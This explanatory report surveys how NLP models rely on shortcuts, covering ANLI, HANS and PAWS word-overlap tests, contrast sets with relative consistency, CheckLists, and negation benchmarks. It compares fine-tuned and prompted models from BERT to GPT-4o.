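| Basic (negation, comparison, cause and effect, idioms) | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Names, pronouns and family relations | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky (wordplay, rearranged syntax, implied meaning) | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Outside facts and plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

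The fall in numerical questions may show that retraining worked, since workers would have to find other weaknesses once the target model had learned to handle dates. But round 3 also used fewer Wikipedia articles, which tend to open with dates, so the change of source could have caused the fall.

The last row shows that about six in ten questions require some knowledge of the world or a judgement of what is plausible. Large models learn more facts in pretraining than small ones, so they can score higher on these questions just from having learned more facts. A rise in the ANLI score therefore does not directly measure how much less a model relies on shortcuts.

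Wrong labels account for only a small part of the remaining errors. The linguist disagreed with the official label on 3.3% of questions in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3. Grok gets 22% of questions wrong. If the test sets have about as many wrong labels as the development sets, those labels could explain at most an eighth of Grok's errors.

For other questions, both the official label and another answer are defensible. In one, a man gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The official label is contradiction, and both verifiers agreed, because in ordinary conversation "some" suggests "not all". In logic, giving all of something includes giving some of it, which supports the target model's answer of entailment. Honda and Oka describe a case in which GPT-4o disagreed with the official label, concluding that a film was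 not in English because it had won the Academy Award for Best Foreign Language Film.

A few labels are now wrong because the answer depends on the current date. One passage mentions a horror film from 2004 and the 1978 original of the same name, and the hypothesis says that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. That was true in 2019, when the worker wrote it, but a model that calculates the ages as of 2026 will be marked wrong. Williams and colleagues noticed the same problem in 2020, in a question about the age of a television film.

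There is better evidence for MNLI about how much of the remaining error reflects disagreement among people. Madaan and colleagues read 40 questions that Llama 3.1 405B had answered "incorrectly" and found some room for interpretation in every one. For a question about Cuba, 31 of 100 people had chosen the same label as the model. Those labels come from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per question for parts of SNLI, MNLI and a third dataset. It doesn't cover ANLI, so nobody can use it to separate models' real mistakes on ANLI from matters of opinion.

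Nie and colleagues did not measure human accuracy on the finished ANLI test sets. The nearest substitute is how often a single verifier agreed with the writer's label, which was 86.1% of the time in round 1, 84.6% in round 2 and 83.9% in round 3. The corresponding figures are 85.8% for SNLI and 85.2% for MNLI, so people seem to find ANLI's labels about as clear as those of the standard tests. By that measure, ANLI is harder mostly for models, and it can fairly count as a test of brittleness.

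The agreement rate of about 85% is only an approximate human score, because the verifiers' own votes decided which questions entered the test, which inflates their agreement compared with a fresh reader's. A group could also do better than an individual. On MNLI, the majority vote of Nangia and Bowman's five annotators was right 92.0% of the time. If one careful person would score roughly 85%, Grok was about seven points short of that in late 2026 and Qwen about ten, while the largest GPT-3 had been about 44 points short on round 3.

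## Word-overlap shortcuts in HANS and PAWS

HANS and PAWS isolate a single shortcut, word overlap, better than ANLI does. Both use pairs of sentences that share most or all of their words, and judging the pairs correctly depends far more on grammar than on outside knowledge.

### Three heuristics and 30 templates

McCoy and colleagues suspected that NLI models follow one of three rules of thumb, which they call heuristics. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a model answers "entailment" whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. Under the subsequence heuristic, it does so when the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. Under the constituent heuristic, that run must also be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. Each rule works for some sentences and fails for others:

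| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. | The actor advised the lawyer. | Yes |
| Lexical overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | No |
| Subsequence | The artist and the student called the judge. | The student called the judge. | Yes |
| Subsequence | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | No |
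| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. | The actor slept. | Yes |
| Constituent | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | No |

For each of the three heuristics, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 questions from each template, for a total of 30,000. A model that always follows the heuristics answers "entailment" every time and scores 50%, no better than guessing. Most of the nouns refer to people who could plausibly do any of the actions, so a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it sounds odd.

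Training on MNLI encourages models to learn these rules, because its training set has 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get those right by learning a second shortcut about negation. After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, scored 39% on one lexical overlap template and 0% on the one that swaps subject and object.

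### How hard HANS is for people

A model's lower score on HANS than on MNLI shows brittleness only if people find HANS no harder, which is only partly true. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS questions, but 95 Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76%. Nangia and Bowman's workers reached 92% on MNLI, though that figure scores their majority vote rather than individual answers. Some HANS sentences mislead readers at first, such as "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager."

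However, the workers made different mistakes from the models. They were right on 75% of the entailed questions and 77% of the others, so they were not simply following word overlap. BERT was right on nearly all the entailed questions but few of the others.

HANS may also exaggerate how much models depend on overlap. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, collected MNLI questions in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. When the premise did not entail the hypothesis, RoBERTa-large was right on 93.6% of these questions but only 56.2% of those in HANS. They point out that HANS relies on constructions that are rare in MNLI, including passives and adverbs like "probably". A model that has not learned how "probably" affects an inference will fail questions that use it, even if it doesn't rely on overlap alone. The 93.6%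 probably overstates the model's ability, because the MNLI questions come from the same source as the training data and contain its other cues, such as the negation pattern.

### Swapped words in PAWS

PAWS applies the same idea to paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) noticed that existing datasets had few pairs like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", so a model could do well on those datasets by comparing the words and ignoring their order.

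PAWS contains sentence pairs made by swapping words within a sentence, and by translating sentences into another language and back, which can change the word order while keeping the meaning. People then judged whether each sentence was fluent and whether the two sentences in a pair meant the same thing. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" are not paraphrases, but a question about preferring "study or job" is a paraphrase of one about preferring "job or study".

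*PAWS* reports that BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored over 90% on ordinary QQP pairs and 33% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised its PAWS score to 85%. BERT could therefore learn to tell whether two sentences with mostly the same words were paraphrases, but it had not learned this from QQP alone.

### Larger models and longer fine-tuning

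Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, tested whether size and more fine-tuning would weaken the shortcut. They fine-tuned models on MNLI and tested them on the lexical overlap questions in HANS, once after one epoch (a single pass through the training data) and again after six. To measure reliance on the shortcut, they defined a score called HEUR:

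HEUR = accuracy where the heuristic is right − accuracy where the heuristic is wrong

For BERT-base after one epoch, HEUR is 97.3 − 3.6 = 93.7. A model that always followed the heuristic would score 100. Each figure in the table is a percentage and is the median of six runs.

| Model | Epochs | MNLI | HANS, heuristic right | HANS, heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 |
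| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 |

Between the first row and the last, accuracy on the questions where the heuristic fails rises by 89 points, while the MNLI score rises by less than six, so MNLI alone shows very little of the change.

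Like other measures based on a difference, HEUR can be low even when a model does poorly on both halves of the test. After six epochs, BERT-base has a fairly low HEUR of 18.5, but its accuracy averages only about 53% over the two halves. It stopped answering "entailment" by default without learning when entailment is correct. RoBERTa-large averages 96%, so it did improve.

That 96% covers only the lexical overlap third of HANS. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, it scored 77.1% on the whole test, which suggests the subsequence and constituent questions remained much harder.

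PAWS also stayed hard. After six epochs of training on QQP, RoBERTa-large correctly identified 94.8% of the paraphrases in PAWS but only 23.9% of the non-paraphrases. The best model was the large version of ELECTRA, another pretrained model of BERT's generation. It got 42.0% of the non-paraphrases right, despite scoring 92.5% on QQP.

Bandel and colleagues found that model size mattered in reading comprehension too. They had crowdworkers rewrite SQuAD 2.0 questions to reuse the passage's words, then asked models whether the passage contained an answer. When there was no answer, the base version of ELECTRA was right 54.6% of the time after six epochs and the large version 72.3%. Both had scored within a point of these figures after one epoch, so longer training made almost no difference here.

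### Learning from rare counterexamples

Tu and colleagues argue that pretrained models learn from rare counterexamples, which can explain why models improved on HANS but not on PAWS. They counted 727 non-entailed examples in MNLI's training data in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. McCoy and colleagues found 261, presumably because they counted differently, but even 727 is less than 0.2% of the data.

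To test the explanation, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed examples from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap. HANS accuracy fell as they removed more, and most pretrained models were close to chance after they had removed 6.4% of the data. Removing the same number of examples at random did not cause this drop.

The explanation also fits the effect of longer fine-tuning. BERT-base stopped improving on MNLI after about three epochs, but its HANS score kept rising until about the tenth. The overlap rule gives the right answer for most high-overlap training examples, so a model can learn the rule early and the exceptions later.

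QQP has only 247 comparable counterexamples, and the pattern models need to learn from them is harder. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 12,000 examples from each challenge set, accuracy quickly reached 100% on HANS but rose slowly to around 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, have more deeply nested grammar, and don't come from a small number of templates.

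Training a model on counterexamples can teach it a new shortcut instead of the intended rule. McCoy and colleagues added HANS-style questions to the MNLI training data but withheld some of the templates. When the only passive premises they added were ones that did not entail the hypothesis, BERT scored 0% on passive premises that did, probably because it had learned to answer "no" whenever the premise was passive.

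Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models acquire the ability to learn more from a few hundred examples during pretraining. Their evidence comes from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. They took 3,000 sentences that the models had not seen and ranked them by the probability that a group of language models assigned to each.

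| Model | Probable sentences, base → large | Improbable sentences, base → large |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.5 → 2.4 | 11.2 → 9.5 |
| RoBERTa | 2.4 → 2.2 | 14.1 → 9.4 |

The larger models were only 4% to 8% better on the probable sentences, but 15% to 33% better on the improbable ones. This is consistent with larger models handling unusual cases better, but the evidence is indirect. Predicting an unusual sentence differs from learning from an unusual labelled example, and the improbable sentences left more room for improvement.

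### Prompted models on HANS

MT-NLG, a 530-billion-parameter base model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, scored 70.2% on HANS with two solved examples in the prompt. Its score rose to 73% when both examples were labeled "entailment", and to 78.6% when its developers used more examples and shifted the threshold for choosing a label. Part of its error therefore came from a general bias toward one answer. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, never did significantly better than chance.

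The MT-NLG prompts included HANS questions, though from different templates than the question being tested. A model can learn from such examples that shared words don't guarantee entailment, so these scores are not directly comparable with those of models given only MNLI examples.

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave ten models eight MNLI examples each and tested them on 600 HANS questions, 100 for each heuristic and label. The table shows results for seven of these models and the BERT-base results of McCoy and colleagues, averaged over templates. All figures are percentages.

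| Model | Entailed, all heuristics | Not entailed, lexical overlap | Not entailed, subsequence | Not entailed, constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92 | 99 | 70 | 74 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 97 | 99 | 50 | 61 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 94 | 48 | 49 |
| PaLM | 98 | 97 | 57 | 27 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 78 | 36 | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 94 | 99 | 78 | 27 |
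| CodeLlama 34B | 89 | 96 | 56 | 55 |

Most of the prompted models almost never wrongly accepted a hypothesis that rearranged the premise's words, an error BERT made most of the time. They did much worse when the hypothesis appeared word for word in the premise. GPT-4 wrongly accepted about half of those hypotheses, such as "The actor slept" after a premise beginning "If the actor slept". Each score is based on 100 questions, so a score near 50% could be off by about ten points either way, too little to explain the difference.

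Instruction tuning, which turned PaLM into Flan-PaLM, made the model worse on all three kinds of non-entailed question. OpenAI's tuning of code-davinci-002 into text-davinci-002 raised accuracy on non-entailed questions from 81% to 91% but lowered it on entailed ones from 92% to 72%, so it didn't simply remove the shortcut either.

Scores also depend on the prompt. Si and colleagues measured 42.2% for code-davinci-002 on the non-entailed constituent questions, 32 points below the figure in the table. Mueller and colleagues asked whether the hypothesis was "definitely true", which may have made the model less likely to answer yes.

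### Models of 2024 and 2025

Honda and Oka tested newer models on HANS, with eight examples from SNLI, and on PAWS, with eight examples from QQP.

| Model | SNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.8 | 86.9 | 83.0 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2 | 73.1 | 81.1 | 58.1 |
| Phi-4 | 85.5 | 81.0 | 81.1 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8-billion-parameter version) | 59.6 | 74.7 | 74.3 | 48.6 |

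GPT-4o's 88% on HANS is 11 points above RoBERTa-large's score and only three below GPT-4o's score on SNLI. That average could still hide a weakness, because if GPT-4o got every entailed question right, it got only about 76% of the others right. It also did worse without examples. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) gave it only an instruction, and it scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. None of these results covers the models of late 2026.

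### Comparing PAWS scores

PAWS has two English versions, so readers need to know which one the researchers used to interpret a score. According to Google's *Releasing PAWS and PAWS-X* (2019), the Quora version has 11,988 training pairs and 677 development pairs, with no separate test set. The Wikipedia version has 79,798 training pairs and 8,000 each for development and testing.

Tu et al., Bandel et al. and Mosbach et al. all tested on the Quora version of PAWS. Si et al. report the same PAWS score for RoBERTa as Tu et al., so their GPT-3 result is almost certainly from the Quora version too. Honda and Oka describe PAWS as a shift away from QQP, which is consistent with using the Quora version but doesn't confirm it.

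The Quora version is also unbalanced. ELECTRA-large was right on 93.7% of the paraphrases, 42.0% of the non-paraphrases and 56.6% of all pairs, which is possible only if about 28% of the pairs are paraphrases:

0.28 × 93.7 + 0.72 × 42.0 ≈ 56.5

A model that ignored the sentences and always answered "not a paraphrase" would therefore score about 72%. GPT-3's 73.7% is barely higher, so its large lead over RoBERTa is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. If GPT-4o was tested on the same version, its 65.2% is below that baseline. GPT-4o may still understand something about word order, since it could get many pairs of both kinds right. Separate scores for paraphrases and non-paraphrases would show whether it still relies on overlap.

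The label balance also makes an apparent gain from explanations harder to interpret. When Honda and Oka had models write a reason for each possible answer before choosing one, Phi-4's score rose from 69.5% to 75.9% on PAWS but fell from 81.1% to 70.8% on QQP. GPT-4o gained about six points on PAWS and lost about five on QQP. The models may have become better at noticing differences, or only more likely to answer "not a paraphrase".

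On HANS, the same method raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 73.1% to 85.4%, and it lowered the model's SNLI score by only three points. Written reasoning had usually hurt the older models that Mueller and colleagues tested. Their prompts added hand-written grammatical descriptions to the examples, naming the subject or object of each sentence, and had the models write similar descriptions before answering. Accuracy on the non-entailed questions fell for eight of the ten models. GPT-4 dropped from 64% to 58%, and the oldest model, text-davinci-001, dropped from 82% to 2%. A description of the grammar doesn't by itself explain why a hypothesis might be false, whereas Honda and Oka's method required a reason for every label.

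### Does narrow fine-tuning bring the shortcut back?

If a large model did well on HANS from a prompt and badly after fine-tuning on MNLI, the fine-tuning would be the likely cause. Si and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored about the same as RoBERTa on HANS, but they only prompted GPT-3, so their result doesn't show how fine-tuning would affect it. Mosbach and colleagues describe the experiment correctly, while Mueller and colleagues mistakenly write in an appendix that GPT-3 was fine-tuned on MNLI.

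Experiments that did fine-tune models on MNLI mostly found the opposite. Bandel and colleagues found that models relied on overlap most after one epoch and less after six. Mosbach and colleagues found that the larger OPT models improved on the lexical overlap questions as the number of fine-tuning examples rose toward 128, while the smallest still did poorly. When the researchers chose which stage of training to keep by accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions, only the largest models did well on HANS, but some smaller ones also did well when the choice was based on accuracy on HANS. Fifty HANS questions were enough to identify the good stages.

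These results don't rule out that fine-tuning on a full dataset harms much larger models. Stacey and colleagues found that commercial models lost accuracy on harder NLI tests after training on 10,000 SNLI pairs, but those averages don't show whether word overlap was the reason. Flan-PaLM's low scores would be consistent with such harm if its instruction tuning included NLI data with patterns like MNLI's.

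### Grammar and computer code

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether models learn grammatical rules from examples that a simpler rule would fit equally well. In one task, the model had to turn a statement into a yes/no question. For most simple sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb gives the same question as moving the main one. The two rules give different results for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks." The correct question begins with "Haven't", but a model that moves the first auxiliary begins with "Have".

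The second task was to change verbs from past to present tense. In "The yak upon my ravens entertained her zebras", the verb should become "entertains" to agree with "yak". A model that relies only on the nearest noun writes "entertain", to agree with "ravens". In both tasks, the eight examples in the prompt fit both the grammatical rule and the shortcut. The researchers then tested models on 100 sentences for which only the grammatical rule gives the correct answer.

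All the models except text-davinci-001 and GPT-3.5 Turbo did well on sentences like the examples. Scores varied widely on sentences where the rules gave different answers, and model size did not explain the variation. The best of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models was code-davinci-002, whose pretraining text was an estimated 20% computer code. The 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at forming questions and roughly matched it at changing tenses. Mueller and colleagues suggest that code helps because programs contain nested structures and require a model to track things over long distances.

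No two models in the study differed only in how much code they were trained on. CodeLlama is Llama 2 with further training on 500 billion tokens of code, but the tested version also had instruction tuning. The figures for OpenAI's models are estimates. Training on code also gave no clear advantage on HANS, where CodeLlama answered 69% of the non-entailed questions correctly and Llama 2 answered 68%. Code training may help with rearranging sentences but not with judging what follows from them.

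The models' mistakes in forming questions showed that they tended to move whichever auxiliary was not negated, choosing "has" over "hasn't" regardless of its position. The task was designed to detect a different shortcut. The models could not have learned this one from the prompt, because half the verbs in the examples were negative. Mueller and colleagues think it comes from pretraining, because questions in ordinary text begin with "has" more often than "hasn't".

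## Contrast sets, CheckLists and negation tests

HANS and PAWS test for a shortcut that researchers had already identified. Contrast sets make small edits to ordinary questions, and can also reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought of. A model that relies on a cue in the unedited part will give the same answer as before, which the edit has usually made wrong.

### Small edits to ordinary questions

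*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents contrast sets for ten datasets. One of the datasets, MATRES, tests whether a model can tell which of two events came first. In "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", she was picked first. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events and therefore the correct answer.

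Researchers who knew each dataset well, often its authors, wrote the edits by hand. Unlike ANLI's creators, they did not select questions that fooled a particular model. To check that the edits had not made the questions harder, researchers who had not written them answered at least 100 original questions and their edited versions from each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Model, original → edited | People, original → edited |
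|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Decide whether a film review is positive | BERT: 93.8 → 84.2 | 94.3 → 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Decide whether an argument supports a claim | RoBERTa: 90.3 → 85.7 | 91.5 → 90.3 |
| Quoref | Work out whom or what a passage refers to | XLNet: 70.5 → 55.4 | 95.2 → 88.4 |
| ROPES | Apply a cause and effect to a new situation | RoBERTa: 47.7 → 32.5 | 76.0 → 73.0 |

The models' scores fell more than people's on every dataset, so the models were brittle. On Quoref, however, people's scores fell by almost seven points, so harder questions may account for nearly half of the model's drop.

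Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can only reveal failures. A model that correctly answers a few edited versions of a question might still fail on versions the set doesn't include.

### How consistency relates to accuracy

Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which a model answers every question correctly. It can be far below accuracy even for a model that uses no shortcuts. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly and its mistakes are independent, it will get every question in a set of four right only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time.

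Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, therefore compare a model's consistency with what its accuracy would produce by chance. Take *n* pairs of questions, each an original and an edited version, and a model with *a* correct answers in total. If those correct answers fell at random, the probability of exactly *c* fully correct pairs would be:

P(c | a) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a)

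C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose *c* things from *n*. The first term counts the ways to choose the fully correct pairs, and the second counts the ways to choose the pairs with one correct answer. The power of two counts the possibilities for which answer is correct in each of those pairs. The denominator counts all the ways to distribute *a* correct answers over the 2*n* questions. Relative consistency is the total probability of all values up to the model's own *c*, so a figure near 100% means chance would rarely produce a more consistent model.

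In one of their examples, two models answer 100 pairs. The first has 65% accuracy and 45% consistency, and the second has 75% accuracy and 55% consistency. The second is better on both measures, but chance would give it about 56 correct pairs, compared with 42 for the first. The second model's relative consistency is 37.1%, compared with 93.0% for the first.

Gardner and colleagues found similarly low consistency for a parser and for RoBERTa, but relative consistency separates the two results. A parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The parser's accuracy averaged 55.3% over the original and edited sentences, which would give a consistency of about 31% by chance. Its consistency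 was 17.3%, and its relative consistency was close to zero. It tended to attach "with" to the same word whatever followed, so it often got one version right and the other wrong. RoBERTa's consistency on ROPES was almost the same, at 17.6%, but its accuracy was only 40.1%, which gives a relative consistency of 97.8%, so its low consistency, unlike the parser's, is not evidence of a shortcut.

The calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard. In practice, some pairs are easier than others, which concentrates correct answers in the easy pairs and raises relative consistency. A high value is therefore weaker evidence than the parser's very low one.

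### Fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters

Gupta and colleagues examined how much progress larger fine-tuned models had made on these and other tests. They fine-tuned 19 models, from 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on combinations of training and test data collected from papers published between 2020 and 2022. They counted a combination as no longer difficult if at least one model scored above 90% on the standard test and no more than three points lower on the other test. Of 101 combinations, 14 met this standard, and in most of those a small model was enough to meet it.

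Other tests remained hard. For each one, the table gives the best score among models that reached at least 85% on the corresponding standard test, so different rows may refer to different models.

| Test | Best score (%) |
|---|---|
| IMDb contrast set | 95.7 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 |
| ANLI, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | 66.0 / 53.5 / 49.6 |
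| PAWS, Quora version | 50.9 |
| BoolQ contrast set | 79.3 |

On the edited film reviews, the best model matched the 93.9% that Gardner and colleagues measured for people. The BoolQ score is eight points above RoBERTa's in 2020 and about the same as prompted GPT-3's. On HANS, the best models had learned to handle rearranged words but still got about three in ten questions wrong when the hypothesis appeared word for word in the premise. These questions were also GPT-4's main weakness.

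Better training data may help with those questions. Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, on WANLI, an NLI dataset they consider of higher quality than SNLI or MNLI. The model's accuracy held up on all three parts of HANS, but it was lower to begin with. It scored 78.3% on WANLI's own test, while the best models on HANS had scored about 92% on their own tests.

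### CheckLists

An average score on a large test doesn't show which abilities a model lacks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted a method from software engineering to identify them. A CheckList is a collection of small tests, each for one ability, such as handling negation, synonyms or the order of events. Some tests ask very simple questions. Others change the input, either in a way that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typo, or in a way that should. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment model had already tested it extensively but still found new bugs with a CheckList.

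Gupta and colleagues ran 53 such tests on models fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions. All the models scored above 89% on QQP, yet each exceeded 95% accuracy on fewer than 45% of the tests. Accuracy was below 60% on 15% to 35% of the tests, depending on the model. On seven tests, covering five abilities, no model scored above 60%.

Larger models generally did better, but accuracy on several tests fell by ten points from one size to the next. Two newer 13-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Tülu 2, did no better than T5-11B. Gupta and colleagues tested nothing larger than 13 billion parameters, so their results can't show whether still larger models would do better.

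*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied a similar method to larger models. It used 36 rules for how a change in the input should affect the answer, in tasks that included NLI and question answering. Over about 550,000 tests, the models broke the rules 18% of the time on average. GPT-4 had the lowest failure rate, at 14%. Failure rates for individual rules ranged from 0% to 80%, so the average depends heavily on the choice of rules.

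### Instruction tuning and consistency

Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B, an instruction-tuned version of T5, on contrast sets, with eight solved examples in the prompt. On every dataset, its consistency was well below its accuracy on the original questions. Any model that makes mistakes will have some gap between the two, so the comparison with earlier models is more informative. Flan-T5 was much more consistent than the 2020 models on IMDb, Quoref, ROPES and MC-TACO, a test about the timing of events. On BoolQ and on DROP, which asks for calculations based on a passage, its accuracy rose without a matching gain in consistency.

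Asking Flan-T5 to explain its answers did not raise consistency on any dataset. Sampling several explanations and taking the most common answer helped on only two, MC-TACO and MATRES. The model's instruction tuning had included training data for all but one of the datasets, so the gains since 2020 don't show that it would be as consistent on unfamiliar tasks.

### Negation in longer passages

The exception was CondaQA, a set of 14,182 questions about negation. Negation suits contrast sets because a small edit can reverse what a sentence implies. Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) had crowdworkers take a Wikipedia passage containing a negation and write three new versions. One paraphrased the negation, one changed what it applied to, and one removed it. In a passage about the 2020 coronavirus outbreak, selling and transporting alcohol were both illegal. In one edited version, selling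 it was illegal but transporting it was legal. The workers then answered the same questions for all four versions.

The table gives each model's accuracy and its consistency, which is the share of questions it answered correctly for all four versions. The last column is accuracy raised to the fourth power, roughly the consistency to expect if mistakes were unrelated. All figures are percentages.

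| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Expected consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 54.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-3, 8–9 examples | 52.4 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| InstructGPT, 8–9 examples | 60.9 | 20.3 | 13.7 |
| InstructGPT with written reasoning | 66.3 | 27.3 | 19.3 |
| Flan-T5-11B, no examples | 67.5 | 31.6 | 20.8 |
| UnifiedQA-3B, fine-tuned | 73.3 | 42.2 | 28.8 |
| People | 91.9 | 81.6 | 71.5 |

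GPT-3 was the only model with lower consistency than expected, which suggests that it often gave the same answer regardless of the passage. Instruction tuning made a large difference, and here written reasoning helped too. The best model was still about 40 points less consistent than people.

UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained on 20 question-answering datasets, shows the effect of size more clearly. Without CondaQA training, its consistency rose from 16.2% at 220 million parameters to 40.0% at 11 billion. Johnson and Marasović also found that the 3-billion-parameter version had higher relative consistency than the 770-million-parameter one, so the larger model's advantage went beyond higher accuracy.

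The fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter version still tended to miss changes in meaning. Some passages were edited to change what the negation applied to. Among questions the model had answered correctly for the original passage, it got 91.0% right after the edit when the answer stayed the same, but only 63.2% when the answer changed.

Small models can improve a lot with the right training. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, report that RoBERTa-large reached 33.5% consistency on CondaQA after extra training to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation. This was 20 points higher than without the extra training. It was also higher than InstructGPT's score with written reasoning, though RoBERTa was also fine-tuned on CondaQA.

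New tests of this kind are expensive to write, and language models are a poor substitute for crowdworkers. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had models write versions of CondaQA and DROP. The questions were often valid, but they were easier for models than the human-written ones.

### Single and double negation

Shorter negation tests also show a large effect of instruction tuning. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT on NLI questions with "not" added to the main verb. GPT-3 scored 26.7% on the SNLI questions, which is below guessing, and 52.5% on the RTE questions, which is close to guessing. InstructGPT scored 64.0% and 76.7%.

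Increasing model size alone did not improve results, and on one test it seemed to make them worse. In that test, models completed sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a type of", and larger models were more likely to choose a word that made the sentence false, such as "medicine". InstructGPT did slightly worse on this test than GPT-3. Truong and colleagues add that ChatGPT did well on difficult examples in a small check, so their findings may not apply to later models.

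InstructGPT also failed on MoNLI, a set in which negation reverses an inference. If a man owns a dog, he owns a mammal, but if he does not own a dog, he may still own another mammal. InstructGPT scored 47.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and only 40.0% when the prompt pointed out that the question involved negation.

*ScoNe*, by She, Bowman and colleagues (2023), extends MoNLI to 1,202 contrast sets of six questions, which differ in whether each negation affects the inference. "The cowboy did not fall off a horse" entails that he did not fall off a racehorse. Without "not", the inference fails, because he could have fallen off another kind of horse. Adding a negation elsewhere, such as saying that the competition "was not too important", does not change the inference.

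The table compares InstructGPT, given examples and asked to reason, with DeBERTa. "General NLI data" means MNLI, ANLI and FEVER.

| Negations in the question | DeBERTa, general NLI data | DeBERTa, MoNLI added | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 96.2 | 99 |
| One, with no effect | 86.0 | 87.5 | 97 |
| Two, with no effect | 81.5 | 99.5 | 98 |
| Two that cancel out | 91.0 | 8.9 | 89 |
| One that reverses the inference | 5.0 | 100.0 | 69 |
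| One that reverses it and one with no effect | 5.0 | 100.0 | 43 |

InstructGPT averages 82%, but a model that ignored negation completely would still score 67% by getting four of the six rows right. InstructGPT is weak on the two rows that such a model would get wrong.

DeBERTa replaced one shortcut with another, as BERT had with passive premises in HANS. At first, DeBERTa mostly ignored negation. After training on MoNLI, where a single negation reverses the inference, it also reversed the inference when two negations cancelled out. Adding ScoNe's training questions raised its score to 100% in every row.

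The format of the task accounts for part of InstructGPT's weakness. Jingyuan She and colleagues also had the model finish short stories that required the same kind of reasoning, such as one about a boy who is not a fan of maths and has to take calculus. Its endings made sense 92% of the time without examples in the prompt and 95% with them.

### Models of 2024 to 2026

By 2025 the better models handled negation well in many logic problems. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models scoring above 90% overall were generally reliable on patterns with negation. GPT-4o was an exception, scoring at or below chance on three of those patterns when the prompt included no examples.

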